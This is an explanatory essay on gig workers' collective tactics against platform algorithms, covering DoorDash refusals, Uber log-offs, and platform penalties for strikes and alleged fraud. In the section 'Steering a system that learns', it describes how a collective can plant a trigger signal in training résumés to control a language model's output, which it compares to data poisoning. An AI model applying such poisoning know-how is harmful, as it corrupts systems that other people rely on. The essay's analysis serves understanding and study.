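Two drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one DoorDash driver declined a delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to reject any order that paid less than $7. According to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), the group had 40,000 members by April 2021, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. Levy was turning down about 99 percent of his offers.

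The group's moderators enforced the $7 minimum by suspending members who questioned it, which they called "a trip to the dungeon." A former moderator, Josie Lindström, claimed to have suspended hundreds of people and told Bloomberg News, "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work." Amy Lee, a driver near Dallas who ran a website about gig work, objected that costs and pay differ between regions and that members publicly humiliated anyone who disagreed.

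The drivers inferred DoorDash's rule from their own offers, and others have reported the same pattern. One driver told the Asbury Park Press (2024) that about 85 percent of his deliveries had a base pay of $2, and that it rose as more drivers declined. The labor activist James Farrar, whom Sigg and colleagues quote, said a Deliveroo offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals.

### What the refusals are worth

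Sigg and colleagues turned the drivers' theory into a model. An order starts at base pay $r$ and goes to a random idle driver. Drivers in the collective refuse anything below a threshold $t$, and everyone else accepts at any price. Each refusal adds $d$ to the pay, and the app offers the order again at random, possibly to the driver who has just refused it. The number of refusals needed to reach the threshold is

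$$Z = \frac{t-r}{d}$$

With base pay of $3, raises of 25 cents and a threshold of $7, $Z$ is 16. Suppose a constant share $q$ of the idle drivers belong to the collective. The chance that an order gets at least one refusal is $q$, the chance of at least two is $q^2$, and so on up to 16, when the pay reaches $7 and anyone will accept. The expected number of refusals is therefore

$$q + q^2 + \dots + q^{16} = \frac{q\,(1-q^{16})}{1-q}$$

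Multiplying by 25 cents gives the average raise per order. A refuser gets the order only if the order reaches a refuser 17 times in a row, which has probability $q^{17}$.

| Share of idle drivers who refuse | Average raise per order | Orders that refusers deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.25 | Almost none |
| 90% | $1.83 | 17% |
| 99% | $3.68 | 84% |
| 100% | $4.00 | 100% |

Lindström was roughly right that all the drivers have to take part. Most of the gain comes only when nearly everyone joins, because one driver who accepts early ends the bidding and collects whatever raise the refusers have already produced.

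The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because drivers who accept an order are then busy and leave more of the next orders to the refusers. In the simulations by Sigg and colleagues, one order arrives each minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, so 30 drivers can carry them all. If 60 drivers are logged in and only six accept everything, those six can carry at most a fifth of the orders, and the refusers get the rest at the full threshold price. If 30 of the 60 accept everything, they can carry every order and the refusers may get none.

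The result therefore depends heavily on how many drivers are available. When drivers are scarcer than orders, no one else is free to take a refused order, so a refuser can wait for the price to reach the threshold. The simulations assume base pay of $4 and driving costs of $3.60 an order. Under those assumptions, a refuser clears $6.80 an hour from such orders when drivers are scarce, while a driver who accepts everything clears 80 cents.

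When there are more drivers than the orders need, some of the gain goes to free-riders, who accept everything and benefit from others' refusals. Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver still earns more than without the campaign, whatever the size of the collective. But once the surplus of drivers is large enough, drivers who refuse orders earn less than free-riders, and the smaller the collective, the smaller the surplus needed for this to happen. Large surpluses are common in gig work. Sigg and colleagues cite a count of 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. The proof assumes that customers wait through any number of refusals, but real customers may cancel.

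Sigg and colleagues suggest that the collective work in shifts. If the 54 refusers in the example split into two shifts, the number of drivers on the road at a time would fall from 60 to 33, close to the 30 needed. In the simulations this helped large collectives, but it requires drivers to agree on when they work. They would also log in and out in blocks, the kind of pattern lockstep detection looks for.

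Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports a test that drivers in a Facebook group ran themselves. Those who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour, and those who declined selectively grossed $21.15, in each case over slightly more than nine hours. The test mainly shows that drivers earn more by being selective, though Sigg and colleagues treat it as evidence that the strategy works. A driver who turns down a $3 order is free when a $9 order arrives, and would benefit even if no other driver declined orders. The model leaves out this advantage because all its orders start at the same pay. Showing that refusals raise pay would require following individual orders from one offer to the next, using records that DoorDash has.

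### Logging off until the fare rises

Uber drivers have tried to raise fares by logging off together. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, studied how drivers regain some autonomy from Uber's software. They found drivers guessing at how it worked, resisting it, switching to other apps and gaming it. According to a University of Warwick news release, the researchers interviewed drivers in New York and London and analyzed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople. One driver wrote there, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week. The posts show that drivers planned log-offs, but not how many took part or whether fares rose.

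In 2019, a driver at Reagan National Airport told the local television station ABC7 News that drivers knew when planes landed and all switched off their apps five minutes earlier. They switched back on when the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Uber said the behavior was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards to help prevent it. If those safeguards work, Uber can recognize at least some of these log-offs, and would find it hard to argue that its software could not tell them from ordinary absences.

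Schröder and colleagues, whose price data showed repeated evening spikes at this airport, also used game theory to work out when a log-off pays. In their simplest model, two drivers compete for an average of $D$ customers, where $D$ is between one and two. If $S$ drivers are online and $S$ is less than $D$, the fare is

$$p = p_{\text{base}} + p_{\max}\,\frac{D-S}{D}$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the normal fare and $p_{\max}$ is the largest possible surge fee. If both log off, they can return and accept customers before the fare falls again. If only one does, the other is sure of a customer at the higher fare, and the one who logged off gets only the leftover demand. The table shows each driver's expected income with a normal fare of $10 and a maximum surge of $5.

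| What the drivers do | 1.2 customers on average | 1.8 customers on average |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $6.00 each | $9.00 each |
| One logs off | $10.83 online, $2.17 offline | $12.22 online, $9.78 offline |
| Both log off | $9.00 each | $13.50 each |

With 1.2 customers, both drivers would earn more if they logged off together, but each does better by staying online whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so drivers would need trust or enforcement to sustain a joint log-off. With 1.8 customers, logging off is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so drivers hardly need to organize. Between these extremes, each driver may want to log off only if the other will.

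Drivers gain less from logging off when higher fares drive customers away. This may be why the spikes appeared late in the evening, when passengers have few other ways to get home. Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers who would each stay offline for at most 20 minutes. With demand held constant, the drivers' choices alone produced short, repeated spikes like those at the airport.

### Steering a system that learns

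DoorDash's reported pay rule and the surge formula in this model are fixed. Other platform software learns from data, and workers can try to influence what it learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a group has to be to do this.

In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on records from a whole population. A share $\alpha$ of the population forms a collective. Its members add a signal to their records, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and change the label to one they choose, such as "database administrator." They succeed if the trained classifier gives that label to any résumé with the signal. If the classifier makes the best possible use of its data, their success rate $S(\alpha)$ satisfies

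$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. $\Delta$ measures how strongly ordinary records with the signal point to some other label, and is at most one. Suppose there are 100,000 résumés, 100 of them from the collective, and the symbol appears by chance in one in 10,000 ordinary résumés. The collective's 100 examples far outnumber the roughly ten others with the symbol, and the formula guarantees success at least 90 percent of the time. If the symbol appeared in one in 100 ordinary résumés, the collective would need to submit about 9 percent of all résumés for the same guarantee.

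Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a language model to tag each résumé with up to ten technology skills, and inserted a small dash after every 20 words in the collective's résumés. When they also changed the skill labels, fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés were enough to control the model's output. Mendler-Dünner puts the number at about 25 in slides on the work.

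Workers often can't choose the labels in a company's training data. When the researchers changed only the text, and only in résumés that already had the target skill, they had to change about 10 percent of those résumés, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset, to reliably get the skill onto the model's list of tags. They couldn't reliably get it to the top of the list. Fraud detection would be even harder to influence, because its labels usually come from disputed payments or the company's own reviewers.

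The theorem can also work against workers, since it applies no matter who supplies the wrong labels. Few other records look like a mass log-off, so a company that labels even a small number of participants as fraudsters could skew its next fraud detector against log-offs.

Security researchers would call the résumé technique data poisoning. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the technical similarity but say their approach is "decidedly not adversarial" because members are legitimately pursuing their own interests. That defense depends on what the signal is used for. A group can use it to stop a model from relying on a sensitive trait without misleading anyone, but freelancers who use it to get tagged with skills they lack deceive clients for gain.

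#### What weakens a collective

The guarantee assumes that the company trains on everything it receives. A company that strips unusual formatting from résumés would remove the dash, and one that discards outliers might remove the collective's records. The collective could make its records harder to filter out by using a more common signal, but it would then need many more members. In the experiments, models with less training were also harder to steer, though a company that cut training short for this reason would probably lose accuracy.

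*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that defenses against a single manipulator may not stop a group. Its theoretical results also suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

Differential privacy is a way of training a model that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, usually by adding random noise. The limit loosens as more people act together. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number the company chooses. For $k$ people the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one person can raise a probability by at most 11 percent, ten people by at most a factor of 2.7, and 100 people by at most a factor of about 22,000, which is effectively no limit. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action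 against models trained with differential privacy.

Collectives can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which two groups with their own aims tried to influence the same classifier or recommendation system. They warn of unexpected interactions. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note that real campaigns are usually split among several groups. They derive guarantees that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' actions.

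Free-riding is a problem here too. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs a worker $c$ and that outsiders get a share $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining then pays only if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If a worker loses 0.3 by joining and outsiders get half the benefit, success has to exceed 0.6 before anyone has a selfish reason to join. A résumé collective could tell only its members what the signal is, which would keep outsiders from benefiting. #DeclineNow couldn't exclude outsiders because the raise went to whichever driver got the next offer.

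### How platforms respond

In 2021, DoorDash rewarded drivers who accepted at least 70 percent of offers and met other conditions by making them "Top Dashers". According to Vice, they had priority for new orders and could work when the app was limiting the number of drivers. Latu's *‘Just raise the base!’* describes a screenshot in which the app asks a driver to confirm a refusal and warns that it would lower her acceptance rate.

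Giving Top Dashers priority for orders would weaken a boycott even if every refuser kept refusing. In the model, the app offers orders to idle drivers at random. If it instead favored drivers who usually accept, refusers would get a smaller share of offers. If that share fell from 90 to 50 percent, the average raise would drop from $1.83 to 25 cents. Drivers who refused orders for the campaign would lose the same benefits as drivers who were just choosy, without DoorDash having to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

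In 2021, DoorDash's app required drivers who declined an order to pick a reason from a list the company had written. Levy showed the list to a reporter and pointed out that it had no option for low pay. Anyone at DoorDash who relied on those answers would have had no direct record of a pay boycott. The company did know about the campaign, and told Bloomberg News that drivers were always free to reject orders but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries.

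Drivers can also be unsure how refusing orders has affected them. Mission Local (2022) followed a DoorDash driver named Gantt, who had refused poorly paid orders, as drivers are advised to do. When his phone went quiet in an area marked as busy, he wondered whether the app was ignoring him "because I didn't take every order," but he had no way to tell a penalty from a slow afternoon.

DoorDash also hid part of the pay. Before accepting an order, drivers saw a guaranteed minimum, which could leave out some of the tip. The company said in 2019 that this would give more drivers a chance at valuable orders. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), hiding the full amount gets drivers to gamble on bad offers, and DoorDash sometimes bundles an untipped order with a better one. Both practices make a fixed threshold harder to apply. For example, an order shown at $6 might pay $10. Some #DeclineNow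 members saw the full amount by running an old version of the app.

A ceiling on pay is a more direct response, and managers interviewed by Dasgupta and colleagues described such limits on delivery fees. In the DoorDash example, a ceiling of $5 would mean that no offer reached $7. Drivers who held out for $7 would get no orders, while those who accepted everything would still collect the smaller raises. Uber limited the surge fee at Reagan National after the reports about log-offs. Schröder and colleagues argue that such caps don't work and may even backfire where passengers are very sensitive to price, because a low cap keeps fares from rising so far that passengers leave, which makes logging off less risky for drivers. They suggest more shared rides and better public transport instead.

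Companies can also change the pay formula so that workers' actions have less effect on their pay. Uber drivers in the United Kingdom used to get a fixed share of the fare, so a higher fare meant higher pay. In early 2023, Uber introduced a system in London that lets the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers who volunteered their data. After the change, average hourly pay was lower, Uber's median share of the fare was higher, and drivers could no longer predict their pay from similar earlier trips. Whatever Uber's reasons for the change, a log-off that raises fares under this system may not raise drivers' pay.

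Recruitment can have the same effect as a new formula. The law professor Veena Dubal told Bloomberg News that companies pay bonuses to attract new drivers, who don't know about the campaign and accept what others refuse. In the model, these recruits add to the surplus of drivers and reduce the share who refuse. Dubal observed that drivers who try to shift an algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end."

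### Manipulation, bargaining or price-fixing?

The argument for treating coordinated refusal as bargaining is that drivers have a right to decline each offer, and those who decline are truthfully saying they won't carry that order for that price. #DeclineNow published its threshold and recruited openly. DoorDash could still pay $7, find another driver or leave its offer unchanged. Employees who threaten to stop work unless they get a raise use the same kind of pressure.

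A critic could reply that many members would have accepted a $5 order on their own and refused it only because of the agreement, which raises the price-fixing objection. Competition law generally forbids independent businesses from agreeing on prices, but often makes an exception for employees who bargain through a union. DoorDash treats its drivers as independent contractors, so a shared $7 minimum, with punishment for members who accept less, resembles an agreement among competing sellers. Sigg and colleagues compare DoorDash's pay rule to a reverse auction, in which the price rises until someone accepts. Drivers compete by accepting early, and the campaign asked them to stop doing so.

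Drivers can reasonably answer that the company already sets the terms for all of them. DoorDash makes every offer, decides how much a refusal adds to the pay and withholds some of the information. A driver can't quote a customer a different price. It seems inconsistent to treat drivers as independent businesses when they coordinate but not let them set prices as independent businesses do. This is a strong argument for letting them bargain collectively, though it doesn't show that any particular country's law allows it.

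Even if the price-fixing objection is right, it does not make the refusals fraud. Competitors can fix prices without lying to anyone, and the #DeclineNow drivers told the company what they were doing. A platform could object to the agreement or challenge it in court without marking the drivers' accounts as fraudulent.

The surge log-offs are harder to defend, because the passengers who pay the higher fare have no part in the dispute and can't tell that the shortage is artificial. The drivers at Reagan National said that Uber kept 35 to 40 percent of fares and that they could not cover their expenses. Those are good reasons to demand higher pay, but the shortage is still artificial.

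It is therefore fair to call a brief log-off timed to raise the fare "manipulation", but Uber could respond without permanently deactivating the driver. If a driver went offline just before a surge and came back during it, Uber could withhold the extra pay for the trip that followed, explain why, and let the driver say so if they had stopped for fuel.

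## What has happened to the scores and accounts of workers who went on strike?

The clearest evidence of how a strike can affect a worker's score comes from Bologna, Italy. In December 2019, three local unions belonging to CGIL, Italy's largest union federation, sued Deliveroo over its shift-booking system. According to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), they argued that the system penalized riders for missing work for lawful reasons, such as a strike or a child's illness. The court ruled in the unions' favor on December 31, 2020.

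### Two scores and three booking times

Deliveroo's software, "Frank", forecast how many riders the company would need in the coming week and offered a matching number of places in each shift. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., a second group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m. Later groups had to choose from the places that were left. Borzaga and Mazzetti (2022), in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori*, report that a rider who booked at 11 a.m. could get up to 40 hours a week, while one who booked at 5 p.m. might get only two.

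*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the two scores that determined when a rider could book shifts. The reliability score fell when a rider booked a shift but did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. The participation score counted how often a rider was available at the busiest times, 8 to 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Riders could cancel a shift without penalty until 24 hours before it began. Canceling later or not turning up hurt their statistics, which covered their last 14 working days.

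Deliveroo never showed the court exactly how scores translated into booking times, so this example uses invented thresholds. Suppose riders must have attended at least 95 percent of their booked shifts to book at 11 a.m. One rider booked a shift on each of the last 14 working days and worked them all. On Friday afternoon, riders call a strike for that evening, when it is too late to cancel without penalty. The rider joins the strike, so attendance over the last 14 working days falls to 13 out of 14, or 93 percent, and the booking time moves to 3 p.m. Most dinner shifts are taken by then, so the rider gets three shifts a week instead of five and, at 50 euros a shift, loses 100 euros a week.

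The missed shift drops out of the calculation after 14 more working days. This would take nearly three weeks at five shifts a week, but it takes nearly five weeks at three. The penalty lasts longer because it reduces the number of days the rider works. One evening on strike costs the rider about 470 euros in lost shifts, on top of that evening's pay.

If riders announced a strike several days ahead, they would have time to cancel their shifts without penalty, but Deliveroo would also have time to offer those shifts to other people. Riders could therefore protect their scores only by making it easier for Deliveroo to replace them.

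### Why the court found discrimination

An Italian law on delivery work extends the ban on discrimination to self-employed riders, including in their access to the platform, so the judge did not have to decide whether the riders were employees. The ban covers religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. It doesn't mention unions, but Italy's highest court had held in January 2020 that "belief" can include union membership and union activity. The Bologna court followed that reading and treated a strike as a way of acting on a belief.

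The court found that Deliveroo's 24-hour rule was indirect discrimination, which means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The rule applied to everyone and was not specific to strikes. But anyone who joined a strike at short notice would break it, and the software recorded their absence in the same way as that of a rider who missed work for no good reason.

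A witness told the court that Deliveroo could already prevent a loss of points when an accident kept a rider from the next of several consecutive shifts, or when the system had a fault. The company therefore had a way to take reasons into account, but it had not extended this to strikes, so the score did not distinguish a strike from carelessness. Borzaga and Mazzetti conclude that the company knowingly discriminated by choosing to treat different situations alike. The evidence supports the point about choice, but it doesn't show that Deliveroo wanted to hurt strikers, and the court did not need to find that it did.

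The rules on evidence also helped the unions. Once the unions had presented facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it, but the company submitted no evidence of how the algorithm worked. It claimed that riders could cancel until a shift began, or log in 14 minutes and 59 seconds late, without affecting their statistics. Its own contract and website contradicted the claim about cancellations.

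Deliveroo also argued that strikers could keep their scores by logging in without making deliveries. The judge answered that they would have to travel to the booked zone to log in, and that going to work is incompatible with a strike. Some Italian scholars, whom Purificato criticizes, thought that a mass log-in without deliveries was the more effective protest. Such a protest could count as fraud under Uber's terms in Brazil.

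The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros and to publish the ruling on its website, with an extract in a national newspaper. The judge chose the amount partly because the company had used the system throughout Italy.

Deliveroo had dropped the booking system on November 2, 2020, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. After the ruling, it said in VICE's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* that the judgment concerned "a historic optional booking model". It also objected that the case had not revealed a single actual instance of discrimination. The unions did sue on behalf of riders they could not name. Italian law allows this when nobody can readily identify the victims. The test is whether a rule would put people at a disadvantage, which a judge can work out from the rule itself. But the ruling doesn't establish how many strikers lost shifts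 or how much income they lost.

This case clearly fits the route from resistance to misconduct in which a score leaves out workers' reasons, rather than either of the other two. Nobody accused the riders of fraud, and no detector flagged them. The penalty can be explained without retaliation, since a rider who overslept would have lost the same points. Deliveroo had a legitimate reason to discourage no-shows, which leave customers waiting for their food, but it could have kept the score and excluded strike days, as it could for system faults.

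The unions' choice to sue under discrimination law mattered. In February 2021, a court in Florence rejected a case that unions had brought against Deliveroo under a different law, which bans anti-union conduct, because the court read that law as covering only employees.

### Davao: suspended before the protest began

A blocked account is a harsher penalty than a lower score because it immediately ends all work on the platform. In July 2021, Foodpanda riders in Davao City, Philippines, were angry about falling pay. The company had replaced a flat fee of 55 pesos a delivery with one based on distance, and Edmund Carillo, president of a local riders' association, said he now took home 29 pesos. The group planned to stay offline on July 14 and 15.

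On July 13, 2021, Foodpanda suspended about 30 riders for 10 years, according to Inquirer's *Foodpanda suspends riders for 10 years* (2021). Two days later, 300 to 400 riders rallied in the street, and the company suspended another 70 who took part. It then invited suspended riders to fill in an online form. Those who gave information about the protest could get their accounts back. As of July 18, 43 accounts were still suspended, Carillo said.

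The company's explanation changed over the following two weeks.

| When (2021) | How Foodpanda explained the suspensions |
|---|---|
| July 13, notice in the app | It had received reports that the riders planned not to show up for their shifts |
| July 17, email to a newspaper | The riders had broken their agreement, "causing disruptions to operations" |
| By July 22, as the labor secretary reported it | "Technical glitches" |
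| Late July, open letter | 37 riders had broken their agreement, including by making fake bookings and inciting others to break theirs; a glitch had produced the ten-year message |

The glitch in the third explanation affected only the wording of a penalty that people at Foodpanda had already decided to impose. In its open letter, which Daily Guardian's *foodpanda PHL cites glitch in riders' 10-year suspension* (2021) printed in full, the company wrote that it had made "the difficult decision" to remove the 37 riders. Its software did not recognize the option for removal and sent the message about a ten-year suspension instead. The letter rules out the idea that software misread a protest, although Inquirer's *Foodpanda apologizes for 'technical glitch' that suspended riders for 10 years* (2021) reported the glitch as the cause of the suspensions.

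On July 13, Foodpanda acted on "reports" before anyone had logged off, so a detector could not have mistaken the log-off for fraud. Carillo believed that someone had tipped off management.

The charge of fake bookings is more serious, since inventing orders is fraud in the ordinary sense. But the letter listed fake bookings alongside inciting others, and Foodpanda did not say how many of the 37 riders had made fake bookings or how it had found out. Readers therefore could not tell how many of the riders had done anything except organize. Carillo told Rappler that the company had accused one rider of a fake booking. An automated detector may have flagged that rider, but there is no evidence of this.

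Seven riders took Foodpanda to the National Labor Relations Commission, which rules on employment disputes. In June 2022, its labor arbiter, Rovyne Jumao-as, found that they were regular employees and that Foodpanda had dismissed them illegally. She awarded them 2.2 million pesos in back wages and separation pay. According to MindaNews, the seven told her that other riders had returned to work through the whistleblower form, but that they could not because the company had identified them as leaders. Inquirer's *Food delivery firm asked to pay dismissed Davao riders P2.22M* reported that three other complainants lost because Foodpanda showed that it had not cut off their access.

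The commission upheld the decision in December 2022 and called the long suspension "a dismissal in disguise" (MindaNews). Foodpanda said it had appealed (Manila Bulletin, *NLRC rules in favor of 7 delivery riders in Davao City*, 2023). In October 2023, the arbiter released a bond to the riders as part of the 4.2 million pesos the company was supposed to pay them (MindaNews, 2023).

Here a manager classified a planned protest as a breach of contract, which is the third route. Retaliation explains the penalties far better than a detection error does, because Foodpanda penalized riders for planning a protest, changed its reasons, and offered to return their accounts in exchange for information about it. The company's best defense is that it was enforcing the freelance agreement. But Arnold de Vera, who teaches labor law at the University of the Philippines, told Inquirer that he saw no violation,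 because the company had said riders could choose their own hours.

### Hong Kong: more pay for working on strike days

Foodpanda responded differently to strikes in Hong Kong. Chan (2025) interviewed 30 people who had joined or helped coordinate strikes there in 2021 and 2022, all but two of them riders. Waqas Fida, a Pakistani rider, began calling for a strike in early November 2021 after Foodpanda suspended his account, which he considered unfair. The suspension came before the first strike and helped cause it, so it cannot have been a punishment for it.

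Foodpanda riders went on strike on November 13 and 14, and the company met their representatives within days. It refused their main demand, a minimum of 50 Hong Kong dollars an order, but agreed to freeze the basic fee until June 2022 and to introduce a better map for calculating distances. The map arrived about seven months late. Riders went on strike again in October and November 2022, and this time the company would not negotiate.

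The riders said Foodpanda instead used pay to counter the strikes. Once organizers had announced the dates of a strike, it raised its rates for those days. After the October strike, it also raised rates in Tuen Mun, one of the districts that had taken part, and riders there did not join the November strike. Chan concludes that a platform can use algorithmic pricing to break up solidarity among workers.

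The evidence for this comes from the riders, who compared their earnings in chat groups and often had few records. Surge pricing would also raise rates on strike days, even if nobody at Foodpanda had decided to undermine the strike. It explains Tuen Mun less well, because pay there reportedly rose after the strike. But that increase may have been a concession, which would mean the strike partly succeeded.

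None of the three routes fits these strikes. Chan doesn't describe Foodpanda blocking strikers' accounts, lowering their scores or accusing them of fraud. Higher pay on strike days can weaken a strike without treating anyone as a wrongdoer. The comparison with Davao also shows how much depends on managers' decisions, since two operations under the same brand faced similar protests, and one negotiated while the other suspended workers en masse.

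### Varanasi: accounts restored in return for a pledge

In April 2025, Blinkit couriers in Varanasi accused the company of blocking their accounts in retaliation for a strike over pay and conditions. Their demands included cotton uniforms for the summer heat. The couriers later got their accounts back.

According to BOOM's *How the Blinkit Protest in Varanasi Exposes Cracks in India's Gig Economy*, Blinkit blocked about 150 accounts and restored around 120 after the couriers promised in writing not to engage in "inappropriate work". Srivastav (2025), in *IDs blocked, restored on apology, say Blinkit staff*, describes this promise as a pledge to stay out of future protests. The couriers also sent the company videos withdrawing their support for the protest. About 30 couriers were still locked out when Newslaundry's *Sweat, surveillance, and silence* (2025) appeared in May.

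A company that suspected these couriers of fraud would want delivery records or an explanation of a payment, since a promise not to protest is no evidence of whether they had cheated. If the reports about the pledge are accurate, Blinkit knew it was dealing with strikers, and retaliation is by far the most likely explanation. The phrase "inappropriate work" is vague, though, and some couriers may have obstructed a store or threatened colleagues. That could justify action against those individuals, but hardly against 150 people.

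The number of blocked accounts also looks too high to be a coincidence. In January 2026, Deepinder Goyal, who ran Blinkit's parent company, Eternal, said that it let go of 5,000 delivery workers a month. About 450,000 people had delivered for Eternal's two platforms on New Year's Eve. Even if they were its entire workforce, Eternal was removing only about one in 90 each month. At that rate, if 1,000 couriers had joined the Varanasi strike, about 11 of them would have lost their accounts within a month, but 150 lost theirs within days.

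Most of this account comes from the couriers and their union, the Gig and Platform Services Workers Union, which supplied the figures. Blinkit did not answer questions from Srivastav's newspaper. A store manager referred Newslaundry to an executive for "security and loss prevention", who did not respond either. There is no evidence that an automated detector was involved. Dinesh Jotwani, a labor lawyer at India's Supreme Court, told Newslaundry that a company can't block workers' accounts just because they strike, but that the workers had no mechanism for complaints.

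### The December 2025 strikes: threats, but no count of blocked accounts

Indian unions called two national strikes that winter, on Christmas Day and New Year's Eve. In a letter that ThePrint reported, they said platforms had refused to talk after the first strike and had threatened workers with deactivation and penalties. The day before the second strike, a union statement in Groundxero's *'Delivery Workers Are Not Slaves of Algorithms'* (2025) warned that resistance would grow if repression continued.

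These are allegations of threats, made by one side in a dispute. Workers were already complaining about blocked accounts before the strikes, and the unions' statements don't include how many people lost their accounts for striking. If the platforms did make the threats, they knew about the strike and could not blame a detector if they carried them out.

The companies said publicly that the strike had failed. Storyboard18's *If the system was unfair, they wouldn't show up* reported Goyal's statement that Zomato and Blinkit had more than 7.5 million orders that day and offered no incentives beyond those usual for the date. According to The Hitavada's *E-com, food delivery services largely unaffected by gig workers' strike* (2026), Zomato and its rival Swiggy had offered couriers extra pay that night. As in Hong Kong, the pay rewarded people for working through a strike, whether or not the companies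 intended this.

In a podcast interview days later, Goyal said of the 5,000 monthly removals, "Most of it is fraud," according to exchange4media's *What Deepinder Goyal revealed about Zomato on Raj Shamani's podcast*. The article also mentions "repeated abuse of the system". A courier who canceled a series of orders in protest could conceivably be removed for such abuse, though no evidence shows that any were.

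For their study of Indian platforms, Kumar and Narayanan also interviewed 21 non-workers, including industry insiders, and these interviews support the unions' general complaint about blocked accounts. The interviewees said that platforms use selfies and location tracking to prevent fraud, and described deactivations "without due process". Workers said that chat support struggled with deactivations, and they wanted a deadline for a person to take over the case. The summary of the study does not connect any of these deactivations with a strike. The study shows that a courier whose account the software blocked by mistake after a protest would have trouble getting anyone to correct it, but it does not show how often this happens.

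### Reports from 2026

The strikes of 2026 have so far added little evidence about detectors. According to Labor Notes, the union UNTA said workers in five states and Mexico City joined Mexico's May 15 stoppage. They were already protesting deactivations when they stopped work, so their complaint is not evidence that any platform penalized them for stopping.

In Switzerland, couriers for the delivery company Just Eat struck in Zurich on November 8 and in St. Gallen on November 13. *Just-Eat-Rider streiken jetzt auch in St. Gallen!* (Komposch, 2026) reported that the company had threatened strikers with instant dismissal and had hired replacements who did not know about the dispute. The article appeared in the newspaper of Unia, a union that supported the strike. If its account is right, Just Eat recognized the action as a strike, and its managers made the threat.

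## What happens to workers accused of fraud, and how often is the accusation wrong?

Some of the most detailed evidence of how a platform decides that a worker has committed fraud comes from lawsuits in Amsterdam against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud, and other drivers wanted both companies to disclose the data and software they used to manage drivers. The cases are not about strikes, but a company would probably handle a mistaken flag on a striker in the same way, so they help show whether anyone would notice the error.

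Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers get their data, brought the cases in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) in Britain and one driver in Portugal. The drivers sued in the Netherlands because a Dutch company owns the Uber app, as van Helden explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (2021). They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, it bans decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

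### Four drivers and a final decision

Uber sent each of the four accused drivers a message saying it had deactivated their account for fraudulent activity. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, only one message described what the driver had supposedly done, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. Van Helden reports that Uber accused drivers of posing as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the driver app to see which trips paid more before accepting one.

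The first practice would be fraud in the ordinary sense. The second is closer to a workaround, since it gives drivers information Uber chose to withhold. It can still harm passengers with cheap trips, who wait longer, and honest drivers, who are left with those trips.

A driver accused of fraud can lose more than fares. The appeal court later noted that the drivers could no longer recover what they had invested in the work and that the accusation could affect their taxi licenses. Uber had also written in an August 2020 email that it might notify police in certain circumstances, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023).

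### Why the appeal court rejected Uber's human review

Uber told the judges that it had not left the decisions to software. Its fraud detection program applied dozens of rules and sent possible cases to a risk team in Krakow, Poland. Team members had to look at other facts as well as the program's output, and Uber deactivated an account only if two of them agreed.

On March 11, 2021, the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's review as meaningful human intervention. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of the review, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021). The court did order Uber to show two of the drivers the personal data behind its decision, because Uber had never specified what they had done, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

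A month later, the same court ordered Uber to restore other drivers' accounts within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. Uber had not taken part in the case, and it called the order a default judgment that was "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. The order is therefore little evidence of whether Uber's accusations were true or how well its staff had checked them.

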